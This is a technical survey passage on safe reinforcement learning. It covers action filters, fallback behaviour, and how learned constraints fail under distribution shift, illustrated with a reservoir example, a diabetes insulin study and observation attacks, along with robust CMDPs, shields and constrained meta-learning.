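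With *action projection*, a filter replaces an unsafe proposed action with the nearest action that meets the condition. If $\mu$ is 0.2 and the object is 1 unit from the edge, moving towards it at the permitted speed of 0.2, the object has to brake at 0.04 or more. If the agent proposes to accelerate at 0.3, the filter makes the object brake at 0.04 instead.

ATACOM, the method that Günster and colleagues build on, restricts the agent's choices in advance instead of correcting them afterwards. The agent chooses among movements along the constraint, and a controller translates its choice into a command for the robot. The controller cancels any drift towards the limit and pulls the robot back if it has crossed it, which requires both the equations of motion and the constraint. The version by Günster and colleagues learns the constraint from data, so the translation changes during training and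 the same choice can lead to different movements at different times. They therefore train the critic on the commands the robot receives. The agent learned more cautiously and slowly when the best policy lay well within the constraints, but was faster and safer when reward and constraint conflicted. An agent that has to learn the constraint from its own failures has no guarantee of satisfying it during its first attempts.

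### When no action is feasible

Even an accurate model can't guarantee that the floor holds at every step if the agent starts outside the feasible set, or if something the model leaves out pushes it there. Methods differ widely in how they respond when this happens.

| Method | Response when nothing meets the constraint |
| --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, *DOPE* | Run the known safe policy |
| SOOPER | Run the conservative policy, even if its own estimated cost is over the limit |
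| Sauté RL | Give the same penalty at every remaining step |
| Reachability constraint | Largely ignore reward and minimise the worst violation ahead |
| Shield | Use whatever default action the designer has specified |
| Barrier function with projection | Find no solution, unless the designer lets the filter relax the condition |

For Liu and colleagues, the difficulty is usually temporary, since a feasible policy exists and the agent only lacks the data to confirm that others are feasible. In Sauté RL it lasts for the rest of the episode, because a negative budget can't recover and every action then earns $-n$. After a fourth unserved day, the reservoir controller therefore gets the same return whether it supplies water or diverts it, however many more days go unserved. A designer who wants the controller to limit the damage has to add a penalty that grows with the overspend.

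A filter that may relax its condition usually incurs a high penalty for doing so, which makes the hard constraint soft again. Other methods assume the problem can't arise. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm, MASE, for relying on an "emergency stop" that can in effect halt time in any state. A warehouse robot may have something close to this, but an aircraft in flight doesn't.

The choice of fallback can matter as much as the floor. Suppose every household must have a full supply every day, but in a drought the reservoir holds only 90% of the water needed for the next ten days. A controller that minimises the worst daily shortage would give everyone 90% of a full supply each day. A controller that minimises the number of days below the floor would provide a full supply for nine days and nothing on the tenth. Both violate the floor, so the designer has to specify separately,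 before the drought, which one the water authority wants.

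## What happens to the constraint when deployment differs from training?

The expected cost $J_C(\pi, P)$ depends on both the policy $\pi$ and the environment's transition probabilities $P$. Training adjusts $\pi$ until $J_C(\pi, P_{\text{train}}) \le d$, where $d$ is the cost limit. After deployment, the same policy runs under $P_{\text{deploy}}$, and the training result does not bound its cost there unless $P_{\text{deploy}}$ is close to $P_{\text{train}}$.

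Suppose the reservoir controller trained in normal years, when every attempt to supply the households succeeded, and a drought then cuts the success rate to 90%. The controller still diverts on 30% of days and tries to supply on the other 70%, so the households get water on $0.7 \times 0.9 = 63\%$ of days instead of 70%. The share of ten-day episodes with more than three unserved days rises from 35% to 54%. The problem is still feasible during the drought, because a controller that diverted on 22% of days would meet the floor.

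The trained controller doesn't switch to that policy because nothing in it responds to cost. During training, the multiplier would have risen until the controller diverted less often. But the multiplier is part of the training algorithm, and the designer usually deploys only the policy network. With CPO, too, the limit matters only when the algorithm computes an update. The controller can adapt only if its observations reveal the drought and it learned in training how to respond. (The policies of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues and of Sauté RL are partial exceptions, since they take a multiplier or a remaining budget as an input.)

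Learned policies tend to settle at the constraint limit, so even a mild drought causes a violation. A controller that diverted on only 20% of days would have kept service at 72%.

### How far the cost can move

A standard result, the simulation lemma, bounds the change in a policy's expected total when the transition probabilities change. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states it for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and it applies equally to costs in that range:

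$$\bigl|J_C(\pi,P') - J_C(\pi,P)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; E_{s,a}\Bigl[D_{TV}\bigl(P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

$D_{TV}$ is the same distance as in CPO's bound, but here it compares next-state probabilities instead of next-action probabilities. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in one of the two environments. In the proof, the change in cost is a discounted sum of one-step errors. Each error can affect the cost of every later step, so $1-\gamma$ appears squared.

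With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average distance of 0.01, the bound is 198. The largest possible total is 100, so this bound, like CPO's worst-case bound, doesn't rule out any possible total.

The bound is a loose worst case, but a shift of this size can still push the cost far above its limit. Suppose a robot incurs no cost in training. In deployment, it has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a pit it can't leave, where every step costs 1. Its expected discounted cost rises from 0 to about 50, while a typical benchmark limit is about 2.5 in the same units. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the tightest possible version of the lemma and finds that the original is loosest when $\gamma$ is close to 1 or the shift is large. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that further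 analysis of the gap won't help much, and that improvements have to come from how the agent or its simulator learns.

In the drought, the average distance is 0.07, seven times as large as for the robot, and the bound is 1,386. But the discounted cost rises by only about 7, because a failed supply affects a single day. The size of the violation therefore depends much less on the size of the shift than on whether the new events lead to states where cost continues.

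### What can change

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under disturbances, sorts disruptions by whether they enter through the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. The drought changes the environment's dynamics, but one could equally describe it as an action that sometimes fails. The two descriptions are mathematically the same because the transition probabilities describe what follows the action the agent chose.

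A change in the starting states can cause a policy to violate its constraint even if the dynamics stay the same, as in the two-state example from the first section.

If the observations are wrong, the environment is unchanged, but the agent in effect follows a different policy from the one it learned. In the reservoir example, households go without water only if the controller diverts on a day when the level is low. A controller that diverts on all days except low ones never leaves anyone unserved. If the gauge then misses one low day in ten, the controller diverts on those days too, and households go without water on about 5% of days.

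A fixed limit on total cost per episode becomes stricter when episodes are longer in deployment than in training. The policy that diverts 30% of the time leaves an expected three days unserved in a ten-day episode and 21 in a seventy-day episode, so the same behavior that meets a limit of three in training reaches seven times that limit in deployment. Rescaling the limit to the episode length is enough only if cost builds up evenly. A controller that runs down a ten-day reserve incurs no cost in ten-day training episodes but may have nothing left to supply on the eleventh day. Discounting can also hide late harm, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a cost 460 steps ahead has only 1% of its full weight.

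The cost signal can also stop measuring the harm. Suppose a pressure sensor at the pumping station records whether households have water, and a pipe bursts downstream. The households lose water, but the sensor still records the day as served. Unlike in the other shifts, the measured cost stays within the limit, so even an algorithm that continued to adjust its multiplier would not react.

Such a mismatch can exist from the start when the designer has to infer the constraint from examples of acceptable behaviour. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), policies that used a learned constraint still violated the true one in all four environments of one test. Violation scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.21 with an earlier method and from 0.04 to 0.09 with the paper's own method.

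### One patient in training, nine in deployment

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of the gap between training and deployment. The study trained agents in a simulation of diabetes care to recommend insulin doses and meals every five minutes. The cost rises when blood glucose falls below 70 mg/dL or exceeds 180, with the heaviest weight on severe lows, which are the more acute danger. The agent receives 14 measurements, including the glucose reading, the insulin still active and the time of the next scheduled meal. It doesn't receive the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rates, which differ from person to person.

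The study covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. In each of these nine groups, Kwon and colleagues trained every algorithm on one virtual patient in one-day episodes. Training lasted five million steps, or about 48 simulated years, and was repeated with three random seeds. They then ran the policies, without further training, for seven days at a time on the group's nine other patients.

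Three of the eight algorithms do not appear in earlier sections. FOCOPS and CUP are alternatives to CPO that use simpler updates, and CRPO switches between raising reward and reducing cost. The results use two clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index penalises both high and low readings, and a lower index is better.

| | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
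| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

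Seven algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on unseen patients. With CPO, glucose was out of range for 5.6 hours a day instead of 3.1. Kwon and colleagues consider a policy safe if time in range is above 80% and the risk index is below 5. All seven algorithms met both thresholds on the training patient, but none met either on the unseen patients. Unlike these seven, PCPO did badly even on its training patient, so its small improvement reflects failed training rather than good generalisation.

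The algorithms that did best on the training patient mostly lost the most, and the differences between them narrowed from 6.6 points to 3.6. One would expect this if some of what they learned was specific to that patient, though chance may explain part of it.

### What the comparison can support

Both sets of results come from seven-day runs, so the drop reflects the change of patient, not the longer episodes. For the same reason, the table doesn't show how large a drop the move from one-day to seven-day episodes would cause on its own.

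Training on one patient is a severe test, because nothing in that training teaches the agent that patients differ or how to recognise a more insulin-sensitive one from recent readings. An agent trained on many patients might do better. Some unseen patients may also be harder to treat under any policy, but we can't check this because the comparison doesn't include policies trained on each of them. It also doesn't include an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, so we can't tell whether constrained training makes the drop larger or smaller.

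The algorithms enforced a limit of 100 on the training cost, not the clinical thresholds. The study shows that patients were less safe, but not by how much the expected cost exceeded its limit. Policies with lower cost did have lower risk in the researchers' plot (the text beside it calls the correlation negative, apparently by mistake).

The patients are simulated, and in the main experiments they follow every recommendation that the simulator accepts. Safety dropped even though the simulator rejects insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and limits how often the agent can recommend a dose.

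### A shield for unfamiliar patients

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield without retraining the policy. The shields in the previous section relied on a correct model of the dynamics, which isn't available for a new patient. This shield uses a learned model that combines several typical patterns of glucose change. The model weights the patterns to fit the patient's recent data, then predicts glucose for the next two hours.

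At each decision, the shield takes the insulin doses with the highest probabilities under the policy and pairs each with every possible meal size. If the predicted glucose for a pair falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set below 180, the shield subtracts a fixed amount from the logarithm of that action's probability. It then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

The shield therefore discourages unsafe actions but doesn't forbid them. Suppose the policy gives an unsafe dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. With a penalty of 5, the smallest in the main experiments, the unsafe dose still has a probability of about 6%. With the largest penalty, 15, this falls to about three in a million. If the shield flags every pair it has checked, the equal penalties leave their relative probabilities unchanged. The policy then becomes more likely to choose an action that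 the shield hasn't checked.

Below 60 mg/dL, a separate rule calls for emergency carbohydrates and no insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the predictive check is off because small prediction errors there made the shield recommend carbohydrates repeatedly. Some readings in that range are already too low.

The paper proves a guarantee for actions that pass the check. If, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model doesn't overestimate glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at any point in the two hours, then glucose stays above 70 with at least that probability. The margin of 10 is about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 on held-out data. In a separate test on unseen patients, however, the average error was between 8 and 30 mg/dL, and above 10 in five of the nine groups. Fitting the model to each patient reduced this error by only 1% to 10%. The proof's condition may therefore fail for the patients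 the shield is meant to protect, so the evidence for the shield comes from the experiments.

Each cell below gives the change in time in range, then the change in glucose variability, both in percentage points. Variability is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and a negative change in it is an improvement.

| | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
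| CPO | +4.7, −2.6 | +13.5, −6.7 | +5.2, −2.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1, −3.2 | +14.2, −5.5 | +4.5, +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9, −3.9 | +12.7, −0.8 | +0.9, +5.0 |
| CRPO | +7.8, −1.2 | +8.0, 0.0 | +11.8, −7.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8, −0.4 | +4.1, −0.8 | +0.7, +5.5 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1, −4.3 | +3.5, −0.4 | +5.4, −1.5 |
| CUP | −0.2, −0.7 | +4.2, +0.5 | +3.7, −3.9 |
| PCPO | −0.1, −3.6 | +2.0, −0.1 | +2.9, −0.5 |

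The gains of 13 to 14 points for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in the paper's abstract come only from type 2 patients with a pump. Three algorithms made glucose clearly more variable in type 2 patients without a pump. Kwon and colleagues suggest that emergency meals cause this, because they prevent dangerous lows by raising glucose sharply.

In a separate analysis that pools all three types of diabetes, the gains are smaller, between 1.3 and 9.2 points. CPO gains 3.5 points there, but its three results in the table average 7.8, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. In the pooled results, CPO, CRPO, PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO return within both clinical thresholds, while CUP, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian remain just outside them. The shield can only choose among actions the policy proposes, so it did little for PCPO.

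A simpler shield with fixed rules, modelled on the automatic cut-off in insulin pumps, often made matters worse. For PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 patients, it reduced the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%, and the risk index rose from 5.5 to 9.4. When a quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, a rule that enforces only one can cause violations of the other. The predictive shield avoids this by checking both limits, but it increased the time for one PPO-Lagrangian test from 11 seconds without a shield to 434 seconds, which may be acceptable when decisions are five minutes apart.

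### Small errors in what the agent observes

Tests on simulated robots also show that a policy can be safe in training and unsafe afterwards, and the effect is far larger when errors are chosen deliberately. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained PPO-Lagrangian policies with a PID-controlled multiplier on two tasks. In Run, a robot had to move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit, and in Circle, it had to run in a circle without leaving a safe region. The trained policies almost never violated these constraints.

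The researchers then changed each number in the robot's observations by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant, leaving the robot's true state and the physics unchanged. One attack searched this range for the observation that would make the policy choose the actions a critic rated most costly. The other searched for the observation that would lead to the most reward. Each cell gives the mean cost, then the reward.

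| | No attack | Attack that maximises cost | Attack that maximises reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Run | 0.2, 561 | 184.0, 625 | 184.1, 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0, 346 | 79.0, 340 | 78.8, 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3, 703 | 65.6, 693 | 120.7, 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3, 447 | 38.6, 248 | 89.2, 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6, 707 | 24.1, 153 | 20.0, 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5, 187 | 67.4, 186 | 80.6, 232 |

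The attack on reward did about as much damage as the attack on cost, and in three tasks it did more. Liu and colleagues explain that any policy that earns more reward than the best feasible policy must, by definition, violate the constraint, so errors that push the agent towards more reward tend to push it over the limit. In four of the six tasks, this attack also raised the reward, so an operator who monitored only reward would think the robot had improved.

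The direction of the error matters far more than its size. Another attack, with the same maximum change, was designed to alter the policy's actions as much as possible whenever the robot was in a risky state. In Car-Run it raised the cost to only 3.7, compared with 184 for the attacks in the table. Random errors were also much less harmful than the two targeted attacks in most tasks.

The attacks use errors chosen to cause harm, and they need access to critics for the trained policy. The results are therefore close to a worst case for errors of this size, and ordinary sensor noise should do less damage. A consistent error in an unlucky direction might still do a lot of damage. For instance, a robot that runs just under its speed limit would exceed the limit at almost every step if its speed sensor read slightly low.

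Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the added cost. The bound grows with the size of the observation error and with how sharply the policy's action probabilities change between similar observations. In further tests, FOCOPS and two other constrained algorithms were also unsafe under strong attacks, so the weakness isn't specific to the Lagrangian method.

### Failed actions and changed physics

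The diabetes study tests what happens when patients follow only half of the agent's recommendations. Subtracting the shield's reported gains shows that, without it, time in range falls by another 2 to 3 points for the seven algorithms that trained successfully. This drop is much smaller than the one from changing the patient, possibly because the agent can observe the resulting glucose level and make another recommendation later, but can't observe a patient's insulin sensitivity.

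Gu and colleagues tested CRPO and a related algorithm, PCRPO, on a simulated walking robot with random noise in either its actions or its cost signal. CRPO's performance deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO performed better with noise than without it. But the noise was also present during training, so these results show how well the algorithms learn in noisy conditions, not whether a policy trained without noise stays safe when noise appears. In a separate benchmark test without a safety constraint, PPO lost reward faster as the noise increased if it had been trained without noise.

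The results are more encouraging, though limited, when the physics changes. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any single step and trains the agent with random disturbances to the dynamics. On a running robot, this method and the three compared with it were all safe during training. When the researchers tested them under disturbed dynamics, the agent trained with disturbances stayed below its limit and earned the most reward. However, the test disturbance was milder than the one this agent had trained with, at a strength of 1.5 compared with 2.0.

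## What can keep a floor in place after a shift?

Random disturbances during training prepare an agent for a range of conditions instead of one. A *robust constrained Markov decision process* states that range explicitly. The designer chooses an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities, and the policy must meet the limit under all of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi,P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi,P) \le d.$$

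Other methods operate during deployment. A shield can check each action against a model of current conditions, or the agent can keep learning under some supervision. Each of these approaches requires some advance knowledge of the shift.

### Preparing for a set of environments

Suppose attempts to supply the households from the reservoir succeed at some rate between 90% and 100%. A controller that tries to supply them on a share $s$ of days then serves them on at least $0.9s$ of days. To guarantee the floor of 70%, it must try on at least 77.8% of days. If the reward depends only on the action chosen, the controller's return falls from 1.3 a day to about 1.22. The return is also lower in normal years, when the controller serves the households on 77.8% of days although the floor requires only 70%.

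The price rises as the set gets wider:

| Lowest success rate in the set | Days on which the controller must try to supply | Return per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 70% | 1.30 |
| 90% | 77.8% | 1.22 |
| 80% | 87.5% | 1.13 |
| 70% | 100% | 1.00 |

No policy can guarantee the 70% floor if the rate can fall below 70%. If the designer planned for a rate of 90% and it falls to 80%, service drops to 62%, which is below the floor.

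This robust problem is no harder than an ordinary one, because the lowest success rate, 90%, is the worst case for every policy, and the designer can train at that rate. In larger problems the worst case depends on the policy, so the algorithm has to find it again after each update. Most of the theory assumes a *rectangular* set, in which the probabilities for each state and action can take their worst values independently of the others. The algorithm can then find the worst case one step at a time, but the result is often too pessimistic, since real conditions are seldom at their worst everywhere at once.

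### When return and cost have different worst cases

A Lagrangian method combines return and cost into one number, which assumes that both can be evaluated in the same environment. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) points out that the worst environment for the return need not be the worst for the constraint.

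*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives an example with two states. An agent earns 1 for each step at its base, where it can stay or try to travel to a site. An attempt succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%, and the agent always goes back to its base on the step after it arrives. The constraint is a floor on the discounted time at the site. Successful trips take the agent away from its reward, so the worst case for the return is 75%, but the floor is hardest to meet at 25%.

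With $\gamma = 0.5$, even an agent that always tries to travel is guaranteed only 0.22, so no policy can meet the floor of 1 used in the paper's own illustration. With a floor of 0.1 instead, the best policy that chooses afresh at each step tries to travel 42% of the time and has a worst-case return of 1.727. The minimum of the dual function is 1.755, which leaves a gap of about 0.03.

A single random choice at the start of each episode closes the gap. Suppose the agent tries to travel at every opportunity in 45% of episodes and never travels in the rest. This mixture meets the floor in the worst case and has a worst-case return of 1.755. In an ordinary CMDP, a policy that randomises at each step could match the mixture exactly. Here, a matching policy would have to try to travel 42% of the time if trips succeed at the lowest rate, but only 37% at the highest. The agent doesn't know the rate,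 so it has to choose one percentage, which can't match the mixture at both rates.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove the general version of this in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024). If the agent may draw one deterministic policy at random for each episode, and some policy meets every robust constraint by some margin, the duality gap is zero. Worst-case return and worst-case cost are then both linear in the probabilities of the draw. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they allow different policies. The practical drawback of the mixture is that the floor holds only on average over episodes. In the example, the agent never visits the site in 55% of episodes.

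*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* keeps the primal-dual approach and trains one adversary, which chooses the transition probabilities that are worst for the whole Lagrangian. The paper states that Slater's condition implies a zero duality gap, which is true for any one set of transition probabilities. But the two-state example satisfies the condition and still has a gap, and a single adversary widens it by raising the dual value to 1.9. The method improved on its baselines in worst-case tests, but the tests scored return minus penalties for violations, and a policy can raise that score without meeting its limits. A primal-dual method may still succeed when there is a gap, but the usual proof that it does no longer applies.

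### Two algorithms for the robust problem

Zhang and colleagues treat the problem as a repeated game. In each round, one player finds the best policy for the current multipliers and the other adjusts them. The final policy is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The difficult part is finding the best policy. Standard dynamic programming picks the best action in each state given the estimated value of the next one, but Zhang and colleagues prove that no such step-by-step rule works for robust constrained problems in general. They do have an efficient method for one kind of uncertainty set, in which the next state follows the training dynamics with probability $1-\beta$ and could be any state with probability $\beta$. The method also requires a *fail state*, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing towards the reward or the floors. Being sent there is the worst outcome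 for the return and for every floor, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary one with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\beta)$. The designer still calculates the floors with the original $\gamma$.

They tested this on a simulated racing car with constraints on driving slowly and driving near the edge of the track. The original discount factor was 0.95, and the robust versions used 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to a $\beta$ of about 2.6% and 5.3%. They then changed the engine power, inertia, braking and steering. The policies with lower discount factors met the constraints under more of these changes, and also had a higher return under some steering changes. The theory covers a different shift, in which the car occasionally lands in the fail state, so the results are evidence that planning for sudden failure also helps with milder changes.

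Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) doesn't use multipliers. It extends CRPO, which can go back and forth between raising reward and reducing cost near the limit and lose track of the best feasible policy it has found. RRPO therefore treats the best return so far as another floor, $d_0$. At each iteration, it estimates the worst-case return and worst-case value of every constraint, and then does one of three things:

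- If the policy meets every floor, including $d_0$, to within a tolerance $\delta$, RRPO saves it and sets $d_0$ to its return.
- If the policy misses one of the designer's floors by more than $\delta$, RRPO takes a step that raises the quantity in question.
- If only the return is too low, RRPO takes a step that raises the return.

As printed, the algorithm leaves the policy unchanged in the first case, so it would repeat that case forever. A working version needs a step there aimed at increasing return.

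After $T$ iterations, RRPO's shortfall in return and its violation are both at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest distance between two members of the uncertainty set. In the drought example, $c$ is 0.1. More training doesn't reduce the second term, and the term grows as the designer prepares for larger shifts, which weakens the guarantee. The first version of the paper left this term out, and the researchers added it after a discussion with readers revealed the error. The proof also requires accurate estimates of the worst case, and it assumes that every policy visits every state often enough under its own worst-case dynamics.

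The experiments are small. In a grid with a short path beside obstacles and a longer path away from them, CRPO learned the short path and RRPO learned the long one, which stays safe when the ground is slippery. In a task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO when gravity was 20% stronger than normal. On a running robot with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method while staying within the limit.

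A fixed uncertainty set also leaves out disturbances that respond to the agent. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of a car merging into traffic, where other drivers may block an aggressive merge but may speed up and close the gap if the car hesitates. Their algorithm models the other drivers as a second agent that tries to do harm, and it applies a large fixed penalty only when the policy falls below the floor. They prove that total regret and total violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes. However, the regret bound is multiplied by a constant raised to the power of the episode length, which is about a million if the constant is 2 and an episode has 20 steps.

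### Checking actions with a model that adapts

A shield can protect a policy that wasn't trained for the new conditions if the shield's model of them is accurate. The diabetes shield's model was often wrong about unseen patients by more than its safety margin.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, re-estimate the model while the robot is running. Their method is for shifts in a quantity the robot can't observe, such as friction or gravity. Before deployment, they train a set of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ on environments with different values of this quantity. The model then predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

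$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^k b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t),$$

and it finds the weights $b_i$ by least squares from recent experience. This takes little computation because only the $k$ weights change.

Suppose a robot loses 0.5 units of speed with each braking step on dry ground. On ice, three braking steps reduce its speed by 0.19, 0.21 and 0.20. If one network represents braking, least squares changes its weight from 0.5 to 0.2, and the model predicts that a robot moving at speed 1 will slow to 0.8 in the next step instead of 0.5. The policy also receives the weights as an input, so it can learn to brake earlier when the braking weight is low.

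The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and removes those that would come too close to danger. It sets the safety margin from the model's past errors, using *conformal prediction*. With 99 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error then stays within the margin with a probability of at least 95%, as long as it comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A shift breaks that condition, so Kwon and colleagues use a version that adjusts the margin as new errors arrive. It can only adjust after the model has made those errors, so in the ice example the robot still has to brake on ice before the model can learn how slippery it is.

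Kwon and colleagues also add a term to the policy's training objective to discourage costly actions. For each action, the term is minus the share of the policy's expected future cost that comes from similar actions. They prove that this doesn't change which policy is best among those that never incur any cost, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy. The term can never lower the objective by more than its weight, which the designer chooses, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

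In simulated navigation tasks, the combined method had a better trade-off between return and safety than the baselines, including when the hidden parameters were outside the training range. The theoretical bound on the share of unsafe steps depends on the model's prediction error, so it is only useful if the $g_i$ can represent the new dynamics. Networks trained on different levels of friction may fit a new level well, but there is no reason to expect them to fit a robot with a broken leg.

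### Checking actions against a set of models

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses the different problem of having to estimate a shield's probabilities from a limited number of samples. Its shield uses a range for each probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence, and protects against the worst values in those ranges.

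The shield starts with a *violation budget*, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the safety rule. At each step, it divides what is left of the budget, $y$, among the possible next states. If $v(s')$ is the budget assigned to state $s'$, the agent may choose actions and budgets at random from a distribution $\rho$ as long as

$$E_{(a,v)\sim\rho}\Bigl[\,\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} E_{s'\sim P}\bigl[v(s')\bigr]\Bigr] \le y.$$

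Each $v(s')$ must be at least as large as the risk that even the safest policy would face from $s'$ in the worst case.

In the grid, the robot has to pass through A3, above the slope, to reach the goal in A4. Suppose it slipped once in 200 recorded moves from A3, a slip there ends in the pit, and the episode ends at the goal. The estimated chance of slipping is 0.5%, but the true chance could be as high as 2.35% (at 95% confidence). With a budget of 1%, a shield that used the estimate would always let the robot pass, at a risk of up to 2.35%. The robust shield lets it move from A2 to A3 with a probability of at most 43%, because $0.43 \times 2.35\%$ is about 1%. When the shield blocks that move, the robot's budget is zero, and it has to stay in the four safe cells on the left.

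If the robot had slipped 50 times in 10,000 moves, the upper bound would be about 0.6%, and the robust shield would always let it pass. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every model in the set, so it never restricts the agent more than necessary given the data. In their experiments, the return recovered as the sample size grew, while agents using shields built on single estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement.

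The guarantee covers an unknown environment that doesn't change. Suppose the ground wears down after the designer collects the data, and the chance of slipping rises to 3%. The shield built from 200 moves limits the risk to about 1.3%, only slightly over the budget. The shield built from 10,000 moves always lets the robot pass, so the risk is 3%. More data from before a shift can therefore make the shield less safe after it. A designer who expects wear can widen the ranges by hand, but then has to decide how wide to make them, as in robust training.

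### Checking that the robot can still stop

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) presents a filter for a four-legged robot that navigates with a laser scanner. Before the robot carries out a command, the filter checks whether the robot could still stop afterwards without a collision. It simulates a stop and compares the robot's position at 20 future moments with the obstacle points from 120 laser beams, which gives 2,400 conditions. A conventional barrier function checks only the current distances, so it may allow a speed from which the robot can't stop in time.

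Checking 2,400 separate constraints at every step would be slow. The filter combines the margins $c_1,\dots,c_n$ into a single number, the *soft minimum*:

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa c_j}.$$

The combined margin is never above the smallest margin and is at most $(\log n)/\kappa$ below it. With $n = 2{,}400$ conditions and $\kappa = 100$, the difference is at most 0.08. If the combined margin would shrink too fast, a formula gives the smallest change to the command that prevents this.

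The filter is active during and after training, and the training algorithm accounts for how the filter changes each command. In the simulated environment that differed most from training, the robot reached its goal in 61.4% of attempts. When Cinun and Hu trained the policy without accounting for how the filter's correction depends on the proposed command, success fell to 6.2%, although the filter still checked every command. So most of the benefit in that environment came from what the policy had learned by training with the filter.

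SAFTER's success rate in the unseen simulated environments was up to 42.4 percentage points higher than one earlier method's and up to 61.4 points higher than another's. Its success rate was 90% in training, and 73.3% and 76.7% on two real courses. These figures measure successful navigation, so they don't show how often the robot violated its safety constraint. For example, a filter that stopped the robot in front of every obstacle would prevent collisions but have a low success rate.

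The filter's model works well in new surroundings because the scanner measures the obstacles afresh, but the way the robot stops is fixed in the model. Suppose that, in the model, speed decays at a rate of 2 per second after a stop command. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would then travel another 0.5 metres. If the rate on wet grass is only 1 per second, the robot would travel 1 metre. The filter would allow that speed 0.7 metres from a wall, and the robot would hit it. The safety proof applies to the model, not the physical robot, and covers the simulated stop only at the selected moments.

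### Adapting from a safe starting point

A robust policy gives up return in every environment because it does not identify which one it is in. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) starts with a safe policy and improves it after deployment. It uses *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Each task is a CMDP with its own dynamics, rewards and costs.

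Training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm. The algorithm samples tasks and discards any that are nearly identical to one it has already kept. It learns a near-optimal policy for each remaining task, plus a single policy that is safe for all of them. It can find this safe policy by repeatedly adjusting the current policy to reduce its violation on the task where it violates the constraint most.

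After deployment, the agent doesn't know which task it faces. It mixes the safe policy with the candidates from training by drawing one policy at random and following it for the whole episode. As evidence comes in, the agent gives more weight to the candidate that suits the new task. With high probability, every mixture it uses meets the constraint.

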